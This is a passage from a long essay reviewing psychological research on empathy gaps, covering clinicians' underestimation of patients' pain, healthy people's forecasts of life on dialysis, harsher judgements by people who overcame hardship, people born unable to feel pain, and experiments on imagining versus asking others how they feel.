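In research published up to 2018, professionals underestimated pain in 78% of studies with fewer than 200 patients, 91% of those with 200 to 400, and 75% of those with more than 500. Ten of the 11 larger studies with the best methods found underestimation. So this finding doesn't depend on small samples, unlike most of the laboratory evidence on empathy gaps.

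The size of the error varies a lot. In *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians*, 77 emergency patients rated their pain at 7.0 on average and doctors rated it at 6.3. The doctor's rating was lower in 70% of cases, higher in 17% and the same in 13%. Because the averages differed by only 0.7 points, most of the underestimates must have been small, unless the overestimates were very large. The difference at the top of the scale matters more for treatment. 48% of the patients rated their pain as severe (8 to 10), but doctors did so in only 26% of cases.

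*Comparison of different pain scoring systems in critically ill patients* found a similar problem in an intensive care unit. Nurses' ratings were within one point of the patient's 73% of the time, which many researchers would count as accurate. But 33% of patients' ratings were 4 or higher, the study's threshold for unacceptable pain, compared with 18% of nurses' ratings. Even if every high rating from a nurse matched a high rating from the patient, the nurses missed nearly half of the unacceptable pain.

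In a 2003 study by Puntillo and colleagues, emergency nurses rated patients' pain 54% to 68% as high as the patients did. If the nurses themselves felt no pain, the projection bias formula gives an $\alpha$ of between 0.32 and 0.46, close to the rough values from the snack, mug and ice water studies. But a single $\alpha$ predicts the same percentage error for every kind of pain, whereas the nurses underestimated abdominal pain and muscle or joint injuries most and were nearly right about headaches and fractures. Loewenstein's idea that people remember a pain better when they can picture its cause fits the result for fractures but not the one for headaches.

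Underestimation also tends to increase with the severity of the pain. Projection bias predicts this, since severe pain is further from what a comfortable observer feels, but uncertainty predicts it too. Nobody can overestimate a pain rated 10 or underestimate one rated 0, and an observer who isn't sure will sensibly guess nearer the middle. Nurses looking after prostate patients in a recovery room were most likely to overestimate when the patient reported no pain, and to underestimate when the patient reported some. Uncertainty alone, however, should leave observers' and patients' average ratings about equal, and in most studies they differ.

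### Suspicion

Prkachin and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which Kappesser, Williams and Prkachin tested two other explanations: that observers have too little information, and that they suspect patients of exaggerating. Doctors and nurses at a large city hospital watched videos of the faces of patients with shoulder pain and rated each patient's pain on a 15-point scale. The patients had rated their own pain on the same scale.

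| What the doctors and nurses had to go on | Average shortfall |
|---|---:|
| The patient's face | About 4 points |
| The face and the patient's own rating | 2.5 points |
| Both, and a warning that some patients were faking to get opioids | About 3.5 points |

Both explanations have some support. Knowing the patients' own ratings reduced the error by about 1.5 points, and the warning brought back about two-thirds of that, even though it concerned only some of the patients. But neither explanation obviously accounts for the 2.5-point error that remained when the doctors and nurses knew the patient's rating and had received no warning. Their work may have already made them somewhat suspicious, in which case the warning only added to it. Or they may have looked at the patient's face, imagined how much pain would make them look like that, and trusted their own estimate over the patient's. An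 empathy gap could contribute to the second possibility, but the experiment can't separate the two.

Many clinicians are already suspicious when patients report pain. *Meta-ethnography to understand healthcare professionals' experience of treating adults*, a synthesis of interview studies about chronic pain, describes a sceptical culture in which professionals were on guard against fraudulent claims. One American GP was puzzled by patients who said their pain was ten out of ten while sitting as calmly as anyone else. In *Differences in nurses' perceptions of self-reported pain and the administered morphine dose*, Park and Lee (2020) asked 472 Korean nurses about two hypothetical patients who both reported a pain of 8. The nurses thought the grimacing patient was in more pain than the smiling one, and would have recorded a higher score. However, the grimacing patient had cancer and the smiling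 one had just had surgery, so the nurses may have been responding partly to the diagnosis.

People outside medicine also doubt others' reports of pain. Kara-Yakoubian (2022), in *Psychologists uncover evidence of a fundamental pain bias*, describes research by Boring and colleagues in which people believed that they reported their own pain accurately but that others exaggerated. De Ruddere, Goubert and colleagues (2012), in *We discount the pain of others when pain has no medical explanation*, showed members of the public videos of patients in pain, with descriptions that either mentioned medical evidence for the pain or said there was none. The observers discounted the pain when the description said there was no medical evidence. Their own comfort can't explain the difference, because it didn't depend on which description they read.

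An official who rules on a prisoner has even more reason than a doctor to be suspicious, and making the official tired would not remove that suspicion.

### Getting used to other people's pain

In *Congruence between health professionals' and patients' pain ratings*, Solomon concluded from the literature that clinical experience seems to increase underestimation of patients' pain. In one study of burn victims, nurses with more experience tended to underestimate pain, while those with less tended to overestimate it. However, Prkachin and colleagues cite four other studies that found no such effect.

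The best evidence that exposure itself changes judgement comes from a 2004 experiment by Prkachin and two colleagues. Observers watched short clips of patients' faces and said whether each showed pain. Before each clip, they saw zero, one, five or ten examples of strong pain, depending on their group. The groups were equally good at telling pain from no pain, but those who had seen more strong pain were less willing to say that a face showed it. This may be a brief contrast effect, in which a moderate grimace looks mild after severe ones, and may not be what happens to a nurse over ten years. But it shows that observers can underestimate pain for reasons other than their own comfort.

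Van Boven and colleagues treat desensitisation as another source of empathy gaps. In one experiment, people who had copied out a joke five times found it less funny than people who had copied it once, and also expected it to amuse a first-time listener less. They judged other people's amusement by their own, which had faded. Habituation could produce an empathy gap in the same way if experienced nurses feel less distress at the sight of pain and judge patients' pain by that weaker reaction. If the nurses have only raised their standard for what counts as pain, habituation is a competing explanation. The studies of clinical experience don't distinguish between these possibilities.

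Relatives also see a lot of suffering, but it seems to affect them differently. In a 2001 study, physical and occupational therapists, people who had lived with someone in chronic pain, and people with little experience of either kind watched videos of the same shoulder patients and rated their pain. All three groups gave lower ratings than the patients did, with the therapists furthest off and those who had lived with someone in pain closest. In a 2003 study of older women with osteoarthritis, spouses rated the women's pain higher than the women did, and rheumatologists rated it lower.

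Relatives may do better because they know what to look for, or because they are upset, as the Cyberball teammates may have been. But spouses who rate a patient's pain higher than she does haven't necessarily understood it better than the rheumatologist has. Either they have overestimated the pain or the women have played it down.

### Race and sex

Professionals may also discount some groups' pain more than others'. Kara-Yakoubian notes that women and people from racial minorities face disproportionate scepticism about their pain, which affects their treatment. Chapman, Kaatz and Carnes (2013), in *Physicians and Implicit Bias*, explain how this can happen without deliberate prejudice. Doctors who consciously reject a stereotype still know it, and it can influence how they process information about a patient.

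Being comfortable doesn't by itself explain why doctors rate pain differently in different groups of patients, because a doctor who isn't in pain is equally pain-free with every patient. The difference between two groups' average ratings doesn't measure the size of the bias either, because the groups may differ in how much pain they feel and how they express it. The cleanest test shows observers the same expression and self-report and changes only the patient's apparent race or sex.

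### Why the clinical data can't identify the cause

Doctors and nurses are usually free of the pain they are judging, so an empathy gap could explain their low ratings. But researchers did not change how the professionals themselves felt in any of these comparisons, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from being comfortable and how much from suspicion, habituation or a different use of the scale. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning some clinicians to keep an arm in ice water while they judge the shoulder patients. If being comfortable lowers ratings, the clinicians in pain should give higher ones, even when they already know what the patient reported.

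Zalmay and Williams (2016) found that medical students rated another person's worst pain higher if they had first rated their own worst pain. They suggest that the students used their own experience as an anchor, which would fit the dual judgment model. A simpler possibility is that writing down one high number inclines people to write another.

It also isn't clear that underestimation always harms patients. In a 1994 study of cancer patients, those whose doctors disagreed with them about their pain had substantially poorer pain relief. But when physiotherapists underestimated back pain at the start of treatment, their patients had less pain and moved better four weeks later. Prkachin and colleagues mention one possible explanation, that paying less attention to pain encourages people to get moving. The result could also be a statistical artefact. If patients were having an unusually bad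 day at the first visit, their pain would look underestimated, and most of them would have improved anyway.

### Healthy people imagine dialysis

Healthy people rate life on dialysis lower than patients do, and there are at least three possible explanations. Healthy people may exaggerate how bad dialysis is, patients may exaggerate how well they are doing, or healthy people may underrate everyone's life, including their own.

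Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tested all three. They recruited 49 people with kidney failure, who needed a machine to filter their blood three times a week, and 49 healthy people of similar age, race, sex and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random, about every 90 minutes during the day. At each beep, they rated their mood at that moment from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). People are less likely to adjust an answer about the last few seconds than one about their life as a whole.

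Afterwards, the participants recalled their mood that week. They also imagined being a dialysis patient, and the patients imagined never having had kidney disease. All of these except the measured moods are people's judgements about their own past or imagined state.

| Average mood | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled afterwards | 0.70 | 0.60 |
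| Imagined on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined without kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

The measured difference in mood between patients and healthy people was small enough to be due to chance, though with so few participants, the patients' true average could have been about 0.3 points lower. Healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by about a full point, more than three times as much. They thought they would be unhappy on average, whereas the patients were moderately happy.

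The patients' memories were accurate, so they weren't exaggerating. The healthy people described their own week too gloomily, but only by about 0.2 points, a small part of the error. Most of the error came from misjudging life on dialysis, even though Riis and colleagues had told nearly all the healthy people to imagine that they had been patients for at least a year.

Patients made a similar mistake in reverse. They thought that without the disease they would have been much happier (1.16) than healthy people actually were. Evidently, people can adapt to an illness without realizing that they have. Riis and colleagues suggest that patients imagine the joy of being cured, which would fade, and mistake it for what ordinary health feels like.

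Only 35% of the eligible patients Riis and colleagues approached agreed to take part, so the volunteers might have been unusually cheerful. But most of those who declined filled in a short questionnaire, and their average mood was 0.74. A harder problem is that "very pleasant" may mean less to someone who has been ill for years. Riis and colleagues can't rule this out, but they doubt it because in their other research patients and healthy people disagreed more when the points on the scale were precisely defined.

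Even if the patients' moods really were normal, dialysis could still be very bad for them. People also care about achievement, identity and a sense of meaning, which mood ratings don't capture. A patient can be in good spirits and still be willing to give up a great deal for a working kidney. So the healthy participants may have been right that the disease is worth avoiding, even though they misjudged how the patients felt.

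### Too weak at first, too long afterwards

Psychologists who study how people forecast their feelings have found this kind of error in many other settings. People overestimate how strongly and how long events will affect them, a tendency called the impact bias. This seems to contradict the empathy gap.

Van Boven and colleagues think the empathy gap and the impact bias mostly don't conflict, because people fail to foresee two different reactions to a bad situation. Observers underestimate how badly someone in pain or afraid wants to escape, which produces the empathy gap. Someone who can't escape gradually reinterprets the situation until it seems normal, and observers underestimate this too, which produces the impact bias. The error a study finds will then depend partly on what the researchers measure. Studies of empathy gaps often measure preferences and behaviour, while studies of the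 impact bias measure how people say they feel.

That can't be the whole answer, because the ice water and emergency room studies also measured feelings and found underestimates. Timing helps to explain the rest. Suppose that distress begins at intensity $A$ and halves every $h$ months, so that after $t$ months it is

$$A \times 2^{-t/h}.$$

An observer can both underestimate and overestimate the distress caused by a single injury, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the distress starts at 8 and halves every two months, but the observer expects it to start at 5 and halve once a year. On the first day, when the distress is worst, the observer's estimate is three points too low. After six months, the true figure is 1 and the observer's is about 3.5, which is two and a half points too high. Over the whole course of the injury, the observer expects nearly four times as much total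 distress as the person will feel.

How bad a loss feels depends on attention as well as time. Van Boven and colleagues cite research in which people who had recently broken up with a partner underestimated how bad they would feel on Valentine's Day, when they were surrounded by reminders of the breakup. On most days, work and errands draw attention away from a loss. Dialysis patients can read, talk or watch television even during treatment, but healthy people picturing that life probably think mainly about the machine. Short simulations of blindness have a similar drawback, because they resemble the first minutes of blindness rather than years of living with it.

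So an observer's error doesn't depend only on how long a condition has lasted. Chronic pain can last as many years as dialysis, yet Teske's nurses underestimated chronic pain more clearly than acute pain. This is probably because pain keeps distracting people, so they adapt to it less completely than to a treatment routine. The judgments also differed, since the nurses rated someone else's pain while the healthy participants rated their own imagined mood over a week. The dialysis result therefore doesn't show that people with chronic pain are happier than they look.

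A relative deciding for a patient who can no longer speak may overestimate how miserable a disabled life would be, and so refuse treatment that the patient would have wanted. In a 2004 study that Van Boven and colleagues cite, people under 40 would give up a median of nearly 22 months of life for a better death, with less pain and more family support, while those over 40 would give up none. This doesn't establish which group was right, and the older people may have had less time to spare. But wrongly refusing treatment is a more serious mistake than wrongly accepting it, because doctors can relieve some of the suffering that unwanted treatment causes but can't reverse a death.

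## Whether having lived through it helps

Healthy people were badly wrong about life on dialysis, while patients remembered their own week accurately. This gives only limited support to the common belief that only people who have suffered something can judge it, because those patients were still ill, and people who judge from experience are often looking back on something that is over. Suppose the official ruling on the sleepless prisoner once went two nights without sleep as a young soldier. He knows things about the second night that his colleagues don't, but he is now as rested as they are, and he also knows that he got through it.

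### Judging someone who gives up

*Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren, 2015) reports four studies of how people who have come through a hardship judge someone who hasn't, and a fifth on what onlookers expect. The first involved 54 people from the Chicago area who had signed up for a polar plunge, where people get into icy water. They read about Pat, who joins a team, waits in the cold in his swimming trunks and leaves without getting in. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer questions about him either before the plunge, in a heated waiting room, or in the week after it. On 7-point scales, those who had already done the plunge felt less compassion for Pat (3.54 versus 4.60) and more contempt (2.98 versus 1.90).

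People still waiting for their turn may have been nervous, which would have made it easy to sympathise with Pat. The plunge may also be easier than it looks, in which case those who had done it were simply better informed.

The second study tested whether better information explains the harshness. In it, 135 students read about an employee too tired to finish a screening test. Some had just spent 20 minutes memorising nine-digit numbers for the same test, others had done so a week earlier, and the rest had seen only a description and sample questions. In the third study, 227 Americans read about a man who gives up looking for work after many rejections and starts selling drugs. Some were looking for work, some had done so in the past, and some had never been unemployed.

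| Rating | Never been through it | Going through it now | Been through it before |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Employee's competence (0–100) | 47.4 | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| Willingness to rehire the employee (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.98 | 4.36 |
| Compassion for the unemployed man (1–7) | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.36 |
| Difficulty of overcoming unemployment (1–7) | 5.01 | 5.48 | 4.60 |

In both studies, people still going through the hardship were the most lenient, and those who had already been through it were the harshest. The tired students had the same experience of the test as those who had taken it a week earlier, so knowing what the test was like can't explain why the tired students were more lenient.

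The evidence is weaker that people who have been through a hardship are harsher than people who haven't. Ruttan and colleagues compared people who had come through it with the other two groups combined. Going by the printed figures, the gap between people who had come through it and people with no experience of it was small enough in each of these two studies to be due to chance. The printed margins of error also imply that only about 32 of the 135 students were in the group that answered a week later. If some students didn't answer the follow-up, those who did may have been more persistent and less patient with someone who gives up.

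The fourth study, on bullying, is a better test because it left out people who were still being bullied. Of the 323 participants, 55% said they had been bullied or teased in the past. Each participant read one of three stories about a high-school student. In one, bullies torment the student until he loses control and injures them and some bystanders. In another, he puts up with the bullying. In the third, he commits the same violence out of grief for a dead sibling.

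| Compassion for a student who | Bullied in the past | Never bullied |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lashes out because of bullying | 4.89 | 5.43 |
| Keeps coping with bullying | 5.98 | 5.68 |
| Lashes out because of grief | 4.15 | 4.05 |

Participants who had been bullied felt significantly less compassion than other participants for the bullied student who lashed out. They felt slightly more for the one who kept coping, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.099), and they gave him a significantly better overall rating. Their past didn't clearly affect how they judged the grieving student, so a lower tolerance for violence doesn't by itself explain the results.

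"Never bullied" is a loose label here, because people in that group rated the severity of their own bullying at 2.13 on average, on a scale where 1 meant none at all. So the study compares people who remembered more bullying with people who remembered less.

Onlookers expect experience to have the opposite effect. In the fifth study, 99 of 112 people thought that a teacher who had overcome bullying would punish the student who lashed out more leniently than a teacher with no experience of it. Of the 45 who had been bullied themselves, 42 thought so. The fourth study suggests they may be wrong, but it measured compassion and opinions, not punishment, and its participants weren't recruited as teachers.

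### Forgetting the feeling and remembering the success

Ruttan and colleagues think people are harsh because they both remember past feelings poorly, as Loewenstein described, and know that they got through the experience themselves. Earlier research found that people who complete a difficult task think it easier afterwards and expect to be able to do it again. Someone who got through something hard but can no longer feel how hard it was may wonder why others can't do the same.

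If people only forgot the feeling, they would judge much as if they had never had it, as people did ten minutes after feeling the ice water. Forgetting can therefore explain why the formerly unemployed were harsher than people still looking for work. It can't explain why anyone would be harsher than a person with no experience, so if that difference is real, it must come from something else, such as knowing that one coped.

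The unemployment study gives this some support. People who had found work again thought unemployment was easier to overcome, and this statistically accounted for part of their lower compassion, though only just. A more direct test would take people who went through the same thing and compare those who coped to those who didn't. In the bullying study, 46 participants had fought back, which is too few for a firm conclusion. Ruttan and colleagues point out that people who didn't cope can be hard to find, because a smoker who fails to quit still smokes and has cravings.

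People could also become too harsh without forgetting anything. Suppose ten people attempt a task whose difficulty ranges from 1 for the luckiest person to 10 for the unluckiest, and everyone above 7 gives up. The average difficulty is 4 for those who finish and 9 for those who give up. A finisher who assumes that everyone had much the same experience will therefore underestimate the difficulty for those who gave up, by five points on average. This can't explain the results of the memory test, which every student finished. It may well affect views about unemployment, since people who find work easily soon stop being unemployed. It could also mislead the official, if the soldiers who coped worst with sleeplessness left the army.

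People who have come through a hardship may still be right about the hardship itself. Ruttan and colleagues make this point in a footnote, giving the example of a veteran plunger who tells novices that the cold is manageable. Experience could correct an exaggerated fear and still make people too hard on the few who can't cope. This would matter in drug treatment, where former addicts help to design rehabilitation programmes. They know from experience that recovery is possible, which is useful to a patient who doubts it, but they may be less tolerant of one who relapses.

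### When experience raises compassion

Ruttan and colleagues accept that people often feel more for someone going through something they have endured themselves. In one experiment cited in *Do Histories of Painful Life Experiences Affect the Expression of Empathy*, participants listened to a conversation between a rape victim and her therapist, and those with experience of abusive behaviour felt more empathy for her. The listeners heard someone in distress, and nobody asked them to judge whether she had coped well enough.

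*I've Been there, Too* (Batson, Sympson and colleagues, 1996) is the usual source for the general claim, but its results were mixed. In one study, participants watched someone of the same sex receive mild but uncomfortable electric shocks. Women who had prepared to receive the shocks themselves reported more empathy than women who hadn't, while men who had prepared reported less than men who hadn't. Perhaps the men who had braced themselves expected another man to do the same, which would resemble what happened at the polar plunge. In the other study, participants read a teenager's account of an upsetting experience. Women who had been through something similar felt more empathy, but men who had were no different from other men. Ruttan and colleagues describe the effect for one such experience, teenage acne, without mentioning that it held only among women.

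Bereavement doesn't reliably raise sympathy either. In *Empathic concern and personal distress depend on situational but not dispositional factors*, 45 participants who had lost a close relative reported no more concern for others in pain than those who had not (3.19 versus 3.59), and they felt less distress. Only about a dozen participants had not lost a close relative, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in concern.

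People usually feel no more compassion for a large group of victims than for one, but a history of hardship in general may change this. Daniel Lim and David DeSteno tested the idea in four experiments, which Young (2019) describes in *How personal experience of adversity influences our feelings of compassion towards others*. They asked almost 700 people about past illness, bereavement, violence and disasters, and compared the third with the most adversity to the third with the least. In the first experiment, participants read about the war in Darfur and saw a photograph of either one suffering child or eight. Those with little past adversity felt no more compassion for eight children than for one, but those with a lot felt more for the eight. In another experiment, people who had suffered more were also willing to donate more to UNICEF. Leaving out the middle third makes the effect of adversity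 look larger than it would across the whole population.

Most of these people had presumably never lived through a war, so they weren't recognising their own experience in the children's. Northeastern University's *Here's the secret to unlocking our compassion* reports that people who had been through more adversity were more likely to believe they could help. DeSteno thinks others turn away from mass suffering because they feel powerless, whereas people who have received help in hard times know that even small gestures matter. To check this, he and Lim gave some people a fake test and told them it showed they were good at helping others. Those people then felt more compassion for eight children than for one, even if they had suffered little.

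This is consistent with the harsher judgements at the polar plunge. Believing that people can do something about suffering gives someone a reason to care about eight children instead of looking away, but it can also be a reason to blame a man who seems not to have tried hard enough. The children in the photographs hadn't failed at anything. If the article had described a boy who joined a militia, participants with a hard past might have been less forgiving than the rest.

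### Feeling closer without being more accurate

The official needs to know how bad the second night was, and greater compassion doesn't guarantee a better answer. *Empathic accuracy* is how closely a judgement of someone's thoughts or feelings matches what that person reports. In 2010, Sara Hodges and colleagues measured it separately from concern in a study where 60 women watched videos of 20 new mothers. Twenty of the women had never had children, 20 were pregnant for the first time and 20 had just had their first baby. Women whose experience was closer to the mothers' felt more concern for them. After seeing the women's responses, the mothers also felt better understood by those with closer experience.

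But the viewers who were new mothers themselves were no more accurate. They projected their own experience onto the women in the videos, which would have helped only where their experiences matched. The study had only 20 women in each group, so it could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, both these viewers and the women in the videos felt there was more understanding. If the women in the videos had chosen a confidante based on that feeling, they would have gained sympathy but perhaps nothing else.

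Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer reached a similar conclusion from later research. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they write that a shared experience can make people feel closer to someone while keeping them from seeing how that person feels.

General knowledge may be more useful than having lived through the experience. In *Reading Between the Minds*, Lewis, Hodges and colleagues asked 161 people to infer what new mothers were thinking. Guesses that fitted the stereotype of a new mother were more accurate, especially when the mother's thoughts were typical. A person can learn what new mothers usually worry about without having a baby, but that knowledge will help least with a mother whose worries are unusual.

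Campbell, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) concluded from the five experiments in *Too Much Experience*, including the one with the copied joke, that personal experience often makes people better at judging others' reactions, but that a lot of it can make them worse. According to Duke Today (2014), people who had copied the joke five times were also less likely to share it. If the same happens with hardship, a doctor who has worked hundreds of night shifts may be a worse guide to someone's first sleepless night than a person who has had only one. The finding may not extend that far, though, because exhaustion is very different from a joke and people don't get used to everything.

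People may also rate a pain as milder because it is familiar. *Hot Pain, Cold Empathy*, a conference paper from August 2026, describes interviews with 44 people who ranked painful scenarios by severity. They consistently rated familiar pain as less severe, and the paper concludes that experience reduces empathy. But nobody established the correct ranking, so people who knew a pain may have judged it accurately while people who didn't were too fearful of it, as healthy people were of dialysis.

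### People who have never felt pain

If people needed experience to judge pain, those born unable to feel it should judge it very badly. This rare condition, called *congenital insensitivity to pain*, is usually genetic. People with it don't notice injuries as others do. Of five patients described in *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity*, three had bitten off the tip of their tongue in childhood and three had broken limbs.

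*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared 12 such patients with people who feel pain normally. The patients showed no discomfort at long pinpricks, hard pressure, or temperatures of 0 and 50°C. The Neurocritic's blog post about the study, *Misery and Empathy* (2006), describes the three kinds of judgement that both groups made about other people's pain.

On a questionnaire, the patients rated from 1 to 10 how much various events would hurt someone else, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. Their ratings were much the same as the comparison group's, and they were about as likely to see pain in people's faces. But they also watched video clips of accidents, such as a skateboarder landing on his back or a boxer badly twisting his ankle, in which viewers could neither see the person's face nor hear any cries. The patients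 judged these accidents significantly less painful than the comparison group did. They also disagreed more among themselves and were less upset by what they saw.

So people can learn a lot about pain without feeling it. The patients had presumably heard all their lives that dentistry hurts and mosquito bites hardly do, and had seen what people look like in pain. How much a fall from a skateboard hurts is less widely known, which may be why they did worse on the clips. An official reading a written file is in a similar position if the file gives how long the prisoner went without sleep but not how he behaved or what he reported.

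The comparison group wasn't necessarily right, because it seems nobody asked the skateboarder how much the fall hurt. Ordinary observers also tend to underestimate pain from faces, as doctors and nurses did with the shoulder patients, so anyone whose ratings match an ordinary observer's may be underestimating it too. With only 12 patients, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation on the questionnaire or the faces.

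Patients differed a lot in how much pain they saw, and their emotional empathy predicted much of this difference. Danziger and colleagues measured empathy with a questionnaire about how readily people share others' feelings. Patients who scored higher saw more pain in both the faces and the accident clips. In the comparison group, empathy scores did not predict the ratings. People who have felt pain may be able to rely on that experience regardless of their empathy, while patients may have to make an emotional effort. But a correlation among 12 people is uncertain, and it could also mean that more empathetic patients give higher ratings in general, without being better at telling a bad injury from a minor one.

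In 2009, Danziger and two colleagues scanned the brains of 13 patients who cannot feel pain and 13 other people while they watched injuries and pained faces. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, reports that two regions associated with pain, the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, became active in both groups. Many researchers had taken this activity as a sign that observers simulate another person's pain with their own pain system. Since the patients had never felt pain, the activity may instead reflect how upsetting the scene is. The same regions respond to grief and social exclusion, and the patients may have used feelings like these to understand physical pain.

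The scans also showed that more activity in these regions went with more bodily arousal in the comparison group, but not in the patients. Among the patients, those with higher empathy scores had more activity in areas involved in taking another person's perspective. In *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, Danziger told Science News that patients have to rely on emotional regions and that for them empathy is "far from automatic".

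Later papers describe these patients in conflicting ways. *The Anatomy of Suffering* calls their responses to others' pain blunted, while *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* calls their empathy intact. Both descriptions fit some of the results, since the patients judged pain well from faces and in familiar situations, but less well in accidents shown without sound. The hypnosis paper adds that their brains may have developed differently because they grew up without pain. If so, they don't show how an ordinary adult would judge a feeling he has never had.

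These patients can still suffer from fear, loneliness or grief, and their bodies still bleed and break. Some may even know a form of pain, since Wheeler, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Case Report*, describe a patient with the condition who had neuropathic pain, which comes from damage to the nerves themselves. A patient who has grieved can think of a broken leg as something like grief. An AI judge may never have suffered at all, and if so, it couldn't make that kind of comparison.

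## Imagining harder, feeling a sample, or asking

People who had never felt pain judged familiar injuries about as well as anyone else, probably because others had told them what hurts. An official could likewise ask people who have gone without sleep. The usual advice, though, is to imagine the other person's position more carefully. The official could also try to feel a little of what the prisoner felt, or learn about the empathy gap and allow for it. Researchers have tested versions of all these methods, mostly on judgements much less serious than a ruling on torture.

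### Telling people to imagine

In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described various tests of understanding others to 336 people, about 68% of whom thought that imagining themselves in the other person's position would improve accuracy. The researchers then tested this belief in 25 experiments on judgements of other people.

In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers. They named emotions from photographs of faces, eyes or body postures, or watched videos and tried to spot fake smiles or lies. In the next nine, they mostly predicted the tastes and opinions of a romantic partner or someone they had just met, such as whether the person would enjoy a film, a joke or an evening of bowling. The experimenters told some participants to imagine being the other person and gave others no such instruction.

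The instruction made people slightly less accurate. Across the 25 experiments the difference was 0.23 standard deviations, or about half a picture out of 24 on the test with faces. Results varied between experiments. On the test with fake smiles, the instruction significantly reduced accuracy in one experiment and significantly raised it in another. The overall loss is so small that it hardly matters in practice, but the experiments showed no sign of the gain that most people expected.

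The instruction also didn't reliably make people more confident. It lowered their confidence a little when they judged strangers from pictures and videos, and didn't clearly change it when they knew something about the person. In the second group of experiments, people greatly overrated their own accuracy whether or not they had tried to imagine.

Imagining being someone else did make people rely less on their own point of view. In four of the experiments, participants also read about a girl who puts her violin in a blue container. While she is out, her sister moves it to a red one. Participants who imagined being the girl thought it less likely that she would look in the red container first. But relying less on your own view helps only if you have something better to rely on. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which spouses would have predicted each other's preferences better if they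 had assumed that they agreed.

None of these experiments concerned pain, hunger or craving, which could matter. Eyal and colleagues wanted to know whether imagination gives real insight, so they were wary of questions on which two people were already known to differ in a particular direction. On such questions, any move away from one's own view improves accuracy. Empathy gaps involve this kind of known difference. If a rested official tends to underestimate how bad sleeplessness is, anything that weakens the influence of present comfort should help, even if the official understands sleeplessness no better than before.

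The closest tests are still discouraging. Rested people who tried to answer as if they were tired continued to put more weight on a student's character than tired people did. According to the dual judgment model, people already imagine themselves in the other person's place and make their mistake at that step, so telling them to imagine it again may only lead them to repeat the mistake.

Imagining can also do harm when the other person is an opponent. Epley warns in *Be Mindwise* that taking the other side's perspective can polarise a conflict. Eyal and colleagues cite competitive negotiations in which people who took their opponents' perspective overestimated how selfish they would be. An official who regards the prisoner as an enemy might imagine that he has every reason to lie, and so believe him less.

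### A mug of one's own

*Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers* (Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein, 2000) tested whether people judge others better after sharing a little of their experience, in this case owning a coffee mug. Owning a mug makes people value it more because they dislike losing it. In the first two studies combined, buyers guessed that owners wanted $4.18 for a mug when owners wanted $5.78, and owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.30 when buyers would pay $1.69.

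In a later study, 54 students acted as agents who had $10 to buy a mug for somebody else. Each made one offer. If it met the owner's price, they kept the change, and otherwise they got nothing. The researchers gave some agents a mug to keep, and those agents offered $6.24 on average, compared with $5.36 among the others. Those with a mug also thought they would want more money for one if they were selling ($5.91 versus $5.06), so a generous mood after receiving a present probably isn't the whole explanation.

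Their guesses about the owners improved much less. Agents with a mug guessed that the owner would want $5.35, and agents without one guessed $4.90, a difference that could be due to chance. The owners, who came from earlier studies, had wanted about $7. Owning a mug therefore closed only about a fifth of the gap between the agents' guesses and the owners' prices, even though it clearly changed what the agents did.

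Van Boven and colleagues later wrote that the agents with mugs also made higher profits, but the original paper gives no profit figures for this study. An accepted offer of $6.24 leaves the agent $3.76, and one of $5.36 leaves $4.64, so the higher offer earns more on average only if owners accept it at least 23% more often. That is plausible, since the most profitable offers in the two preceding studies were $6.50 and $8.00.

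Merely imagining ownership had no such effect. In one of those earlier studies, 11 agents first imagined owning a mug and named the price they would want for it. They offered $6.00, and the ten who hadn't done this offered $6.40. The groups were tiny, but if imagining ownership had helped, the first group's offers should have been higher.

The agents still had their mugs when they made their offers. Feeling ice water ten minutes before judging a cold cell made no clear difference to people's judgements, so a sample of an experience may need to last until the judgement is made.

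### Ten minutes in a blindfold

Disability simulations also give people a sample, usually by having them briefly wear a blindfold or use a wheelchair. In a 1972 study, people who had spent time in a wheelchair thought better of an experimenter who used one and were more willing to volunteer for a disability cause. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven likewise found that simulating a disability increased sympathy and liking for disabled people, but it also made participants judge them as less competent.

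Van Boven and colleagues think this is because a blindfold imitates only becoming blind, so it doesn't teach the wearer what a blind person can do after ten years of practice. An employer who tried the exercise might feel more warmly towards a blind applicant but be less willing to hire them. A blindfold could still be a fair guide to the first hour after losing one's sight, so its value depends on which stage of blindness people are judging.

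Ten minutes in a blindfold leads people to overestimate how bad lasting blindness is, whereas one late evening probably leads the official to underestimate how bad a second night awake is.

A sample works better when it contains nearly everything that matters about the experience. In a 2017 experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants guessed how another person had felt about emotive pictures. They were far more accurate when they saw the same pictures than when they watched a video of the person's face. Looking at a picture for a few seconds puts the judge in almost the same position as the person judged, whereas no volunteer can get that close to a prisoner's position.

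### Asking the other person

The last of the 25 experiments compared imagining with asking. Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how strongly the other would agree with each of 20 statements, on a seven-point scale. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all of the statements or half of them.

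| What the predictor did first | Average error, in points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Used any strategy they liked | 1.46 | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about half (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.43 and 6.35 | 14.45 and 13.53 |
| Asked about all | 0.88 | 8.60 | 14.80 |

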